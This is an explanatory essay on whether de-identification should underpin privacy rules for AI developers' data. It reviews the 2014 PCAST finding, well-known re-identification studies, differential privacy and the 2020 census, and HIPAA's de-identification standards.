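# Is de-identification a sound basis for AI privacy rules? The 2014 US presidential council finding and the evidence since

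## What the 2014 report found about de-identification

De-identification means removing or altering details in data so that records are harder to tie to a person. Hospitals do it before they share patient records with researchers, and companies do it before they publish or reuse customer data. Under many privacy laws, organisations have fewer duties for data they have de-identified. *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), is one of the best-known official challenges to that approach. The council found de-identification somewhat useful as an added safeguard, but judged it "not robust against near-term future re-identification methods" and did not see it as a useful basis for policy.

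That judgement matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers hold a great deal of personal data and often have reasons to describe it as harmless. They train models on text and images that real people wrote or appear in, and the trained models can retain particular examples. Companies that run chatbots also keep chat logs, which record what users typed and what the system answered. A developer can make a privacy claim about any of these, stating that the data or the model is de-identified or anonymous and so carries fewer duties. If PCAST was right, regulators should give such a claim little weight by itself. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* reports that some companies have already begun to treat such data less as a safe harbour than as a risk to manage, and that their contracts forbid outside parties to attempt re-identification.

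### How a record without a name leads back to a person

Privacy specialists call a name, an email address or an account number a direct identifier because each identifies a person on its own. Direct identifiers are relatively easy to remove, but the remaining data usually includes quasi-identifiers, details such as a postcode, a birth date or an employer that can identify someone in combination but not alone. *10 anonymisation misunderstandings*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives less obvious examples, such as a person's position at a certain moment or opinion about a certain topic.

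Re-identification means tracing a de-identified record back to a particular person. It usually requires auxiliary information, which is outside data, such as a voter roll or a public web page, that includes the same quasi-identifiers alongside a name. Matching the record to this data is called linkage.

PCAST used "anonymization" as another word for de-identification, so its finding concerns the technique, not the legal category of anonymous data in European Union law. Anonymous data in that legal sense do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to them. Pseudonymised data have codes in place of direct identifiers, and someone with further information, such as the list that pairs codes with names, can reverse the replacement.

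Linkage works because a few ordinary details are often enough to single a person out. If a postcode has 10,000 residents, half of them men, and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, almost six for every resident. Each of the other 9,999 residents has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given resident's combination, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%. About 8,400 of the residents therefore have a unique combination, and anyone with a complete list of the residents' names, birth dates and sexes can match a nameless record from that postcode with one of those combinations to exactly one person.

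If the record instead gives only the year of birth, there are 80 × 2 = 160 combinations. About 60 people share each one, so the chance that a given resident has a unique combination is effectively zero.

With n people and N equally likely combinations, the expected share of unique people is (1 − 1/N)^(n−1), or roughly e^(−n/N), so only the ratio of people to combinations matters. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, proved the general version, which also gives the expected number of combinations that exactly two, three or more people share. In a postcode of 30,000, the unique share falls to about 60%. If the record and the outside list for the smaller postcode both include one more detail with ten equally common values, the share rises from 84% to about 98%. Much of the later dispute over de-identification is about whether the ratio is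 controlled by the custodian, who can make the data coarser, or by a stranger, who can find out more.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that 87% of the US population had a combination of five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and full date of birth that probably made them unique. In 1997 she had used these three details to find the records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data without names. She did this with the help of the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which she had bought for twenty dollars. The list held 54,805 voters, and there were 365,000 possible combinations of sex, birth date and the city's five ZIP codes.

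The 87% figure is often cited in privacy writing, but it is probably too high. Golle repeated the exercise and got 63% with the 2000 census and 61% with the 1990 census. He could not explain why his figures were lower than Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method, though he suspected that the coarse age bands in the 1990 ZIP-code tables contributed to the difference. The science writer Brian Hayes (2014) showed that a rough calculation also gives 87% if it assumes that 300 million people are spread evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes and 100 years of birth dates. Real people are concentrated in the larger ZIP codes and age groups, where they are less likely to be unique.

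Golle's estimates for the US population in 2000 show how steeply uniqueness depends on detail:

| Known along with sex | Unique within county | Unique within ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Birth month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Birth year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |

People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. Golle found that 43.6% of the population shared their county, sex and full birth date with no more than four other people. But nine in ten people under 50 shared their ZIP code, sex and year of birth with at least 39 others.

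To identify someone whose details are unique in the population, an attacker also needs an outside list that includes her and has those details right. Hayes reports an objection from Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University that nobody can prove a combination of details is unique without a perfect register of the population, and voter rolls are not perfect registers. Hayes thinks this objection matters less for privacy than it would in a criminal trial. If researchers have promised confidentiality, even a tentative identification breaks that promise.

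### Search logs and film ratings

Two releases in the following years showed that the problem went well beyond birth dates. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about twenty million search queries from more than 650,000 users. It had pseudonymised the data by replacing each user's name with a number, which kept each person's searches together. Reporters at the *New York Times* picked user 4417749. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes their account, which says the user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it, and copies are still in circulation.

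The identifying clues in the AOL file were in what people had typed. No field was labelled as a quasi-identifier, so a custodian who deleted columns would have missed them. Of the classic re-identification cases, this one most resembles a chat log.

The streaming and rental company Netflix had published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how to find a particular subscriber in the data. The attacker starts with a few details about the target, perhaps some films they have seen, with rough ratings and dates. A program scores every record by how well it fits those details and picks the best match. If no record fits well enough, the program returns nothing, because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records and the target might not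 be among them.

Between two and eight ratings were enough to identify a subscriber's record. The dates could be off by 14 days, and some of the ratings could be wrong. The method tolerates these errors because the data are sparse. Each person has rated a tiny fraction of all films, usually including some obscure ones, and for the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset looks similar. Using public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov identified the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

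Their result also undercut the usual defence, in which a data custodian decides in advance which columns an outsider might know, then blurs those until several people share each combination. With film ratings, an outsider might know any column, and the known columns might differ for each subscriber. They argued that adding enough noise to hide people would also destroy the ratings' value for predicting taste, which was the reason for publishing them.

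### The council's finding and its wordings

On 17 January 2014 President Barack Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to lead a review of privacy and "big data", meaning very large and varied collections of data and the computing power to analyse them. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined the technology. The co-chairs of its working group, the Berkeley computer scientist Susan Graham and William Press of the University of Texas, wrote in the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy* that the group spent 90 days reading the technical literature and consulting outside experts. The other seven members included the geneticist Eric Lander, the physicist James Gates, the president's science adviser John Holdren, Google's executive chairman Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie, senior adviser to the chief executive of Microsoft. Google and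 Microsoft had a commercial stake in rules about collecting data, though that is not evidence of anyone's motives.

Obama had asked PCAST only to assess which broad approaches were technically feasible, not to recommend specific privacy policies. PCAST admitted that technology and policy are hard to separate here, and called its work a snapshot of current technology, though it believed that its main conclusions would last. So when PCAST wrote that de-identification was not a useful basis for policy, it was making a claim about what the technique can do. It had not compared the harm that de-identification prevents with the harm it fails to prevent, or considered what would happen if custodians lost their legal incentive to de-identify data.

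The strength of the finding also varies within the report. The wording is mildest in the executive summary, where PCAST wrote that de-identification may remain somewhat useful as an added safeguard, and that approaches which treat it as sufficient by itself "need updating". The chapter on privacy technologies repeats the point about an added safeguard, but also contains the sentence about near-term methods and the verdict on policy. The wording is strongest in the concluding chapter, where PCAST wrote that "Policy based on protection by anonymization is futile".

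A legislator who took the mild wording literally would keep requiring de-identification and add other duties. One who took the middle wording literally would stop using de-identification to decide whether a privacy law applies at all. One who believed it was futile might see no reason to mention it in law.

All three rest on the same argument, which starts with outside data. PCAST described how organisations merge separate collections to reveal new facts, a process it called data fusion. The retailer Williams-Sonoma, for instance, had combined its customer databases with information on 60 million households, including their income, home value and number of children. Phones, cameras and sensors were adding more data. Even the pattern of a person's social contacts can identify them, since hardly anyone else has the same one. In the postcode example, each new source lets an outsider look up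 more combinations for the same number of people, so a larger share of those people are unique.

Methods for defeating de-identification also improve, and PCAST stressed that people develop the same techniques for legitimate uses of big data. For example, a program may link a shop's online and catalogue records to recognise the same customer, and no government is likely to halt research on such linkage. No one can know, when data are first collected, what a future algorithm will extract from them, so the council thought assurances about privacy more precarious over time than assurances about computer security.

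The last premise concerns existing statutes that rely on de-identification by exempting data without certain identifiers. PCAST's example was the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which protects US school records. PCAST wrote that the result is sometimes "a false expectation of privacy". Such exemptions depend on a list of identifiers fixed at one time, but the outside data and methods that can be used to re-identify people keep changing.

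I would put most weight on this last step, were it not for a gap in the steps before it.

 

PCAST wrote that the feasibility of re-identification increases "rapidly" with additional data, but gave no rate and no series of results over time. Growing data and better methods show that the risk rises, but not how fast or from what level. The council's reasoning also assumes that the detail in released data is fixed, when a custodian can reduce it. In the postcode example, replacing the full birth date with the year cuts the share of people who are unique from 84% to almost nothing, and an outsider would need several more details to single them out again. The argument is therefore strongest for data that lose their value when made less detailed, such as film ratings or free text, and weaker for short tables of a few fields. A footnote in the report mentions that de-identification can be seen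 as a spectrum, but the conclusions do not distinguish between degrees of it.

Later scholarship supports the diagnosis more than it supports the word "futile". *Anonymization*, a review of attacks and defences, describes strong limitations of traditional de-identification in the age of big data, but also concludes that no perfect solution exists. PCAST had no substitute ready either, and described differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation, as far from practical application.

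### The Personal Genome Project example

In its pages on de-identification, PCAST gave one worked example, a study of the Personal Genome Project, in which volunteers publish their DNA and medical details online. The council reported that researchers had correctly identified 84 to 97 percent of the profiles "for which names were provided". That wording is accurate but easy to misread, because the percentage applies only to those profiles and not to all participants.

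*Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name* (Sweeney, Abu and Winn, 2013) began with all 1,130 public profiles on the project's website in September 2011. The researchers tried to name the 579 participants whose profiles showed a full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. They found 130 unique matches in a purchased sample of voter registrations and 156 on a public-records website. They also found 103 names in participants' own uploads, because many had posted compressed DNA files from testing companies, and the unpacked files often had the participant's name in the filename.

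Together, the searches produced names for 241 of the 579 profiles (42%). Project staff checked the names and found 84% correct, or up to 97% if nicknames such as Jim for James counted as matches.

The 84–97% figure is precision, the share of identifications made that were correct. Recall is the share of all targets correctly identified. On the published figures, between about 202 and 234 of the 579 profiles received the right name, a recall of 35 to 40%. That is roughly a fifth of all 1,130 public profiles. High precision matters a good deal because an attacker who knows that most of her guesses are right can act on them, but it does not measure how likely a participant is to be identified.

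The attached files complicate the example further, because a name inside a filename is a direct identifier that nobody removed. Finding one shows that de-identification had not happened, not that it was defeated. Sweeney and colleagues report 74 names that came only from the files, although a table in the paper gives slightly different counts. The counts by source also add up to at least 286 distinct names after allowing for overlaps, more than the 241 put forward, perhaps because one profile could yield both a nickname and a formal name. Whichever counts are used, between a quarter and a third of the names came from the files alone.

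The voter list alone gives a cleaner test of linkage. The researchers made 130 matches with it, and the 121 correct ones covered 21% of the test set, well below the 63% or 87% that the census estimates might suggest. Sweeney and colleagues offer several reasons: their list held only about 72% of registered voters, people had moved since filling in their profiles, and the 87% was an upper bound. A better-equipped attacker would have made more correct matches.

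The project also had not promised participants secrecy. Its founder, the geneticist George Church, proposed in 2005 to drop assurances of privacy because he thought a broken promise would do more damage than an honest warning, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2013) at Harvard Law School. The first ten participants gave their names publicly. Later participants did not have to, but the project told them that re-identification was likely. When the study came out, the Personal Genome Project (2013) replied that all participants should believe they are identifiable, and announced plans to let them add names and photographs to their profiles.

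Press coverage tended to miss this. In *Reporting Fail*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2013) relayed the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz's complaint about a *Forbes* article, which had announced that more than 40% of a sample of "anonymous" participants had been re-identified. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, argued in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that the work was important but did not discredit de-identification.

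Sweeney and colleagues were closer to that view than PCAST's use of their paper suggests. They described an old vulnerability that "could be easily thwarted with minimal loss of research value". Participants could give only their year of birth, make their ZIP code less specific and remove their names from their files, and the researchers built an editing tool to help with the birth date. A hospital releasing the same information under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, would have had to cut the dates to the year anyway.

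PCAST's example shows that publishing full birth date, sex and ZIP code together is dangerous, as Sweeney had shown in 1997. It is poor evidence about near-term future methods, because the method it used was already sixteen years old. The Netflix study would have supported PCAST's argument better, because making that data coarser would significantly reduce its usefulness.

### Rules about use, and when they take effect

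The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Fact Sheet* (2014) lists PCAST's five recommendations. None of them mentions de-identification by name, but it is a reason for the first two. The first is that policymakers should pay more attention to what organisations do with big data than to how they gather and analyse it. The second is that rules should state the intended outcome without prescribing a technology. The other three concern research, training and American leadership.

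PCAST defined a use as a specific event in which a program works on data, or on the results of analysis, and something happens that can harm a person or a group. The council distinguished those who collect data, those who analyse them and those who act on the results, and attributed the harm to the last group. An insurer uses data in this sense when it turns someone down because of an inference about her health. A rule against such refusals would apply whether the insurer got the information from a hospital, a data broker or a re-identified research file. Under this approach, a developer could not escape responsibility by pointing out that a dataset had no names in it.

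PCAST outlined how rules on data use could be enforced. Every copy of the data would carry labels recording its source and permitted uses, and the results of a computation would inherit labels from its inputs. Automatic logs would let auditors detect violations, which would carry civil or criminal penalties. Versions of such systems already existed, mostly in intelligence agencies and large companies. PCAST also thought it might be feasible to regulate the "moment of particularization", when an analyst turns data into information about an individual, as re-identification often does.

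PCAST favored regulating use partly because the alternatives looked no better than de-identification. It argued that deletion fails because holders keep redundant copies, anything that appears on a screen can be copied again, and a company often cannot tell which of its data concern a given person. Keeping data only briefly does not guarantee their safety either. In the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, thieves took card PINs that had existed unencrypted only for moments. The council advised assuming that data, once created, are permanent.

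PCAST judged consent more harshly than de-identification. It wrote that only in "some fantasy world" do people read privacy notices and understand them before they click. The company offers complicated terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the user spends a few seconds on them. The council called this a kind of market failure and wanted to move the burden from the user to the company. A consumer might choose a standard set of privacy preferences from an organisation she trusts, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which would then vet apps for her.

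PCAST based its broader claim that controlling use protects people better than controlling collection partly on an article that Mundie, its member from Microsoft, had published in *Foreign Affairs* that spring. The obvious objection is that a rule on use takes effect when somebody does something with the data, and by then the data may have spread to people whom no regulator can find. Even if AOL had forbidden every harmful use of its search logs, Thelma Arnold's queries would still have been on other people's computers.

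The council's doubts about deletion also apply to labels, because a rogue program that can copy data meant to be deleted can also copy them without their labels, which ends the audit trail. PCAST wrote that the labels would have to be tamper-proof and stay attached to every copy, which is hard to ensure once files leave a company's systems. Penalties can deter an identifiable firm with a reputation to protect, but they are much less effective against an anonymous downloader or a foreign intelligence service.

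PCAST conceded that attention to collection practices may reduce risk in some circumstances, and that limits on collection might work in plainly private settings such as health care if people could give meaningful consent. It also kept de-identification as an added safeguard. Given the timing objection, the purpose of that safeguard is probably to limit what a stranger can learn from a copy of the data that nobody can retrieve.

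## The view that only provable guarantees should count

Some computer scientists drew a stricter conclusion than PCAST from the same evidence. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Arvind Narayanan, Joanna Huey and Edward Felten (2015) asked lawmakers to stop writing exemptions for "anonymized" data unless the custodian uses a method with a mathematical proof of how much it can reveal. Narayanan, who had co-written the Netflix study, made the case more bluntly with Felten in *No silver bullet* (2014), a reply to a defence of de-identification by Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro. Narayanan and Felten wrote that no evidence shows de-identification to work "either in theory or in practice", where "work" means resisting deliberate attempts to re-identify people.

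### Why they distrust risk estimates

PCAST had already stressed that outside data keep growing after a release. Any estimate of re-identification risk depends on an assumption about what attackers know, and that assumption may become false as soon as someone publishes another dataset. Narayanan and colleagues therefore call the risk unknowable, which is a stronger claim than saying it has not yet been measured.

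Their main example is the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from past insurance claims. A team led by the health-data specialist Khaled El Emam de-identified the claims and estimated the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. The estimate assumed, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order of events, such as whether a patient's heart attack came before her broken arm. The organisers also hired Narayanan to probe the data. He assumed that an attacker would know the year of each visit, but not the month or day, and concluded that up to 12.5% of patients were vulnerable. In 2014 the US Medicare agency published payments to named doctors, with their addresses. That file did not cover the contest's years, but a similar one that did would have helped an attacker identify the doctors in the contest data, and then find patients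 through online reviews of those doctors.

The two figures measure slightly different things, and 12.5% is a maximum. Narayanan also thought that El Emam's team had done the best job anyone could, and he knew of no large public database that would have made a mass attack practical. So the example shows that one plausible change of assumptions can shift an estimate about fifteenfold, but not that such estimates are "fundamentally meaningless", as Narayanan and Felten call them. Even they accept that an estimate can serve as a weak lower bound on the risk.

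They overreach again on coarser data. Golle had found that coarser birth dates leave far fewer people unique, and they answer that a more specific outside dataset has the "equal and opposite" effect. This is wrong for the birth date itself, because an outsider who knows the day gains nothing from it if the record gives only the month and year. The answer does hold for the other columns, and modern datasets have many of them. The average customer in the Netflix data had 213 dated ratings, or 426 details to match. A 2013 study of mobile-phone records found that four random points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of people. Two points were enough for more than half, and making the points coarser helped little.

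Another argument is that a flawed data release is hard to fix afterwards. Security engineers disparage "penetrate and patch", the habit of fixing each hole after someone has found it, but a software company can at least send out a fix that users will install to protect themselves. People who hold a vulnerable dataset have no reason to swap it for a less useful version. New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips and disguised the drivers and cabs with a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a code. Licence numbers follow a known format, so anyone could run every possible number through the formula and look up the codes. One engineer estimated that identifying the driver of every trip would take less than two hours. A better formula would have protected the drivers, but a stalker who saw a passenger get into a cab could still have looked up where she got out.

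The lack of known attacks on a dataset is also weak evidence that it is safe. Journals seldom publish a re-identification unless the technique is new, and people who re-identify records for bad reasons keep quiet. Counts of re-identified records also miss some of the harm. If an attacker can narrow Alice's medical record down to ten candidates, and all ten have liver cancer, he has learned her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

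### Who has to prove what

Under the usual practice, a custodian who removes names and similar details may publish the rest, and critics must show that the data are dangerous. Narayanan and colleagues would put the burden on the custodian. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected to strong precautionary rules of this kind because they forbid every course of action, including inaction. Withholding medical data, for example, may delay a treatment. Narayanan and colleagues accept this objection and defend a weaker rule. A custodian must justify any release to the whole public of data protected only by de-identification, and should otherwise keep the data to the narrowest audience likely to yield the benefit, but need not prove that the risk is zero. They thought datasets differ too much for a single legal test, and proposed separate remedies for six common cases.

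| Kind of release | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Companies that track people and say they collect no identifying details | Regulators should not accept this as an adequate safeguard; collect less, aggregate, ask for consent |
| Companies selling data to each other | Contracts that forbid resale and limit uses and retention; disclosure of the sharing in privacy policies |
| Research on company data | Bring outside academics into the company instead of sending data out |
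| Data-mining contests | Fewer contestants, provable methods, or early rounds on artificial data and later rounds on the custodian's own server |
| Scientific research generally | Access for vetted and trained researchers who sign an agreement |
| Open government data | De-identification where records do not follow people over time; provable methods for detailed data, or a delay until they are ready |

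Most of these remedies control who gets the data and on what terms, and involve no proof, so the view is less absolute than *No silver bullet* suggests. The demand for proof applies to legal exemptions and to detailed data that anyone may download. An AI developer who argues that its chat logs need no protection because they contain no names is in much the same position as the tracking companies in the first row.

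They also wanted governments to fund research on provable methods and buy products that use them. They wanted companies to warn people, when collecting data, that re-identification may remain possible.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The only well-developed method that met their standard was differential privacy. It is a property of the procedure that produces a release, and nobody can check for it by looking at the released data. The procedure has to involve chance. The definition compares how it would behave on two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Call the procedure M and the datasets x and x′. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

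Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) caps how much more likely one person's data can make any result, and δ (delta) allows for rare failures of that cap. If both are zero, the output does not depend on anybody's data and is useless. A larger ε allows more accuracy but less privacy. The value of δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes one of n records in full, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody every time. According to lecture notes from OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy, δ should therefore be far below 1/n and ideally around 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion.

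Randomised response, an old technique for asking embarrassing survey questions, is a simple example. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 if her true answer is yes, and with probability 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for the answer "no" is the same, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

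This limits what a snoop can learn from her answer, which she can always attribute to the coin. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that her true answer is yes, or odds of 1 to 9, hearing "yes" can at most triple those odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance.

If the surveyor asks again and she tosses fresh coins, the ratios multiply, so the values of ε add up. The table shows the snoop's suspicion if she says "yes" every time:

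| Times asked | Largest ratio | Total ε | Suspicion, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.3 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 | 4.4 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 | 5.5 | 96% |

The values of δ add up in the same way. A custodian who wants to limit the total has to set a budget and stop publishing from those records when the budget runs out.

Nothing an attacker does with the output of a differentially private mechanism M can weaken the guarantee. Suppose she feeds that output into a program f, along with any outside data, and gets a result in some set T. This happens exactly when M's output lies in the set of outputs that f turns into members of T. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, including that one, so the same ε and δ apply to her result. The proof holds for any outside data and any f, including algorithms that nobody has invented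 yet. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, call this property post-processing immunity. It directly addresses the problem that nobody can know what outside data an attacker will have, and de-identification has no equivalent.

The custodian can still undo the protection by later publishing exact figures from the same records. That release has no finite ε, so the total ε no longer has a useful limit.

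### Accuracy, epsilon and the limits of the promise

Adding noise makes statistics less accurate, especially for small groups. In the coin survey, the expected share of people who say "yes" is 1/4 plus half the true share, so if 40% say it, the true share is probably about 30%. With 10,000 respondents, the coins alone produce a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 respondents, it is nearly 9 points. A custodian who already holds the true answers can do much better by adding noise once, to the total. The usual way of adding noise to a single count gives an average error of 1/ε, which is less than one person at ε = 1.1. If he publishes a thousand counts that all include the same people and divides that ε equally among them, the average error in each rises to about 900. An error of that size hardly matters for a count in the millions but makes a village's count useless. Lecture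 slides from the University of Washington list small groups among the method's open problems, because it hides their contribution by design.

Barth-Jones (2015) complained that re-identification researchers put an unrealistic emphasis on absolute guarantees and fail to recognise the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. This is unfair to differential privacy, whose parameter ε measures that trade-off. Dwork and Roth (2013) also prove in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that, under any method, giving overly accurate answers to too many questions about a dataset destroys its privacy. Barth-Jones's complaint has more force against a law that would accept only provable guarantees, because adding noise suits counts and averages much better than a medical history or a conversation that a researcher needs to read.

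The definition of differential privacy does not set a value for ε. According to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, theorists often advocate a value of about 1, while the Washington slides report that practical applications tend to favour accuracy. A regulator therefore learns little from the label "differentially private" without the numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that its product will make re-identification impossible, which no positive ε can do. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, to help buyers judge such claims.

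Free text raises a different difficulty because the definition depends on what counts as one person's data. In a table of patients it is usually a row, but in a file of chat logs it might be a message, a conversation or everything a user ever typed. Protecting each message with ε = 0.1 looks strict. For a user with 500 messages, however, the losses add up to 50, and a limit of e^50 gives no meaningful protection. The developer can fix this by making the user the unit and capping how many messages each one contributes, but this does not protect people whom others write about. If three relatives discuss a woman's diagnosis with a chatbot, removing any one relative's messages still leaves the diagnosis in the logs. The same difficulty affects language models trained with differential privacy and differentially private summaries of chats.

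Differential privacy also allows some inferences that people may resent. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a man smokes raises his premium. They hold that the study did not violate his privacy, since it would have reached the same conclusion without him. This position is reasonable for a statistician, because a definition that ruled out such inferences would rule out learning anything about smokers. But it does not protect the man from the higher premium. PCAST's proposal to regulate how data is used would at least apply to the insurer.

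### The 2020 census

The largest practical test came from the US Census Bureau. In 2015, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that many of the Bureau's published tables seemed to avoid privacy violations fairly well. The tables contain only counts, but combining exact counts can reveal information about individuals. In the simplest case, given by Dwork and Roth, someone learns how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second number from the first shows whether X has the trait.

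The Bureau tried a large-scale version on its 2010 census. Its researchers treated the published tables as a set of equations and solved for individual records that would produce them. By the Bureau's account, 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched a real person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Using commercial databases, the researchers then attached the right name to about 52 million people, 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied in 2021 that the Bureau had not checked how many matches guessing would produce, and that chance would account for most of them. Their objection weakens the evidence for the attack, but it doesn't change the mathematical fact that enough exact counts determine the records behind them.

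For the 2020 census, the Bureau added differentially private noise to nearly all its counts below state level. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* credits this approach with allowing more detailed tables and letting the Bureau report the effect on data quality more openly than in past censuses. The Bureau had protected earlier censuses by swapping the records of similar households in different places, and it had to keep the details of the swapping secret.

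The Bureau needed a very large ε to produce usable figures. For the file that states use to draw electoral districts, it set a total of 19.61, of which 17.14 covered the data on people, and later tables added more. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the guarantee by itself would allow an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion to end up about 97% sure. Defenders of the Bureau can fairly answer that this worst case assumes an attacker who extracts everything possible from every table at once, and that a real attacker would learn far less. But that answer relies on assumptions about attackers, which the precautionary argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The census shows that noise can protect people better than exact tables do, but at this ε it is not an example of a strong guarantee at national scale.

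The noise also depended on political support. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from all the Bureau's statistical products. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression, or leaving figures out, as a last resort. The department's stated primary objective is accurate and objective information. A post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog points out that the ban extends well beyond differential privacy, to swapping, which the Bureau had used in census publications since 1990, and to the noise in its quarterly workforce figures, which dates from 2002.

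An explainer from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) calls the two remaining methods the oldest and crudest available, and even some critics of the 2020 noise worry about the ban. Coarsening works well for national totals, but it may leave nothing worth publishing for a small town, because the Bureau must still protect confidentiality by law and can no longer do so by blurring the numbers. Officials at a conference in August conceded that the Bureau would have to withdraw entire datasets, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One said that small populations have always been the hardest to protect and are also the ones that disclosure avoidance hurts most.

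## The view that de-identification works when done properly

Defenders of de-identification most want to avoid losing whole datasets. They accept that custodians often prepare data badly and that no method eliminates the risk, but still consider the technique useful. In June 2014, the month after PCAST reported, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the paper that provoked *No silver bullet*. According to ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), they considered the research on re-identification mostly sound and blamed commentators for overstating it. In an ITIF press release (2014), Cavoukian warned of a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which custodians who hear that de-identification fails stop bothering with it.

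Later that month, Cavoukian and El Emam (2014), in *De-identification Protocols*, listed PCAST's report among those that had spread misunderstanding. They argued that the famous attacks were on badly prepared data, and that identifying a few people is weak evidence of the risk to the average record. In a column summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Barth-Jones compared de-identification with door locks and seatbelts, which people accept because they greatly reduce a risk.

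### The two routes under HIPAA

Defenders usually take their standard for proper de-identification from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Once a hospital's records meet that standard, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer covers them and the hospital may share them freely. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to meet the standard.

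The Safe Harbor route uses a list of 18 kinds of identifier. The hospital deletes names, phone numbers, email and internet addresses, Social Security and medical-record numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs and so on, for the patient and her relatives, employers and household. It shortens every date about her to the year and puts everyone over 89 into a single group. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. In the 2000 census, 17 three-digit areas were too small. The last item on the list covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

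Besides removing the listed items, the hospital must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. It fails the standard if it knows that a record gives a patient's occupation as "former president of the State University", even though occupation is not on the list.

Under the alternative, Expert Determination, the hospital relies on someone with suitable statistical knowledge instead of a fixed list. HHS requires no particular degree. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information those people could reasonably get. A column is risky if its values stay the same over time, appear in public records and distinguish people from one another. A birth date meets all three conditions, while a blood-glucose reading changes from test to test and rarely appears outside the clinic with a name attached. The expert then blurs, deletes or alters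 values until the risk that the recipient could identify anyone is "very small", and documents the method and results. HHS gives no number for "very small" and warns that the risk is not zero under either route.

### Turning "very small" into a number

One common way to supply the number is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. An attacker who knows those details about a patient, and knows that she is in the table, then has at least k records to choose from and a chance of at most 1/k of picking hers. HHS illustrates k = 2 with four invented patients:

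| Original age, sex and ZIP code | Published age and ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 15, male, 00000 | Under 30, 0000* | Diabetes |
| 21, female, 00001 | Under 30, 0000* | Influenza |
| 36, male, 10000 | Over 30, 1000* | Broken arm |
| 91, female, 10001 | Over 30, 1000* | Acid reflux |

The custodian has removed sex from the data, and anyone looking for the 15-year-old boy has a 50% chance of picking the right row. The maximum chance falls to 20% with k = 5 and to 5% with k = 20.

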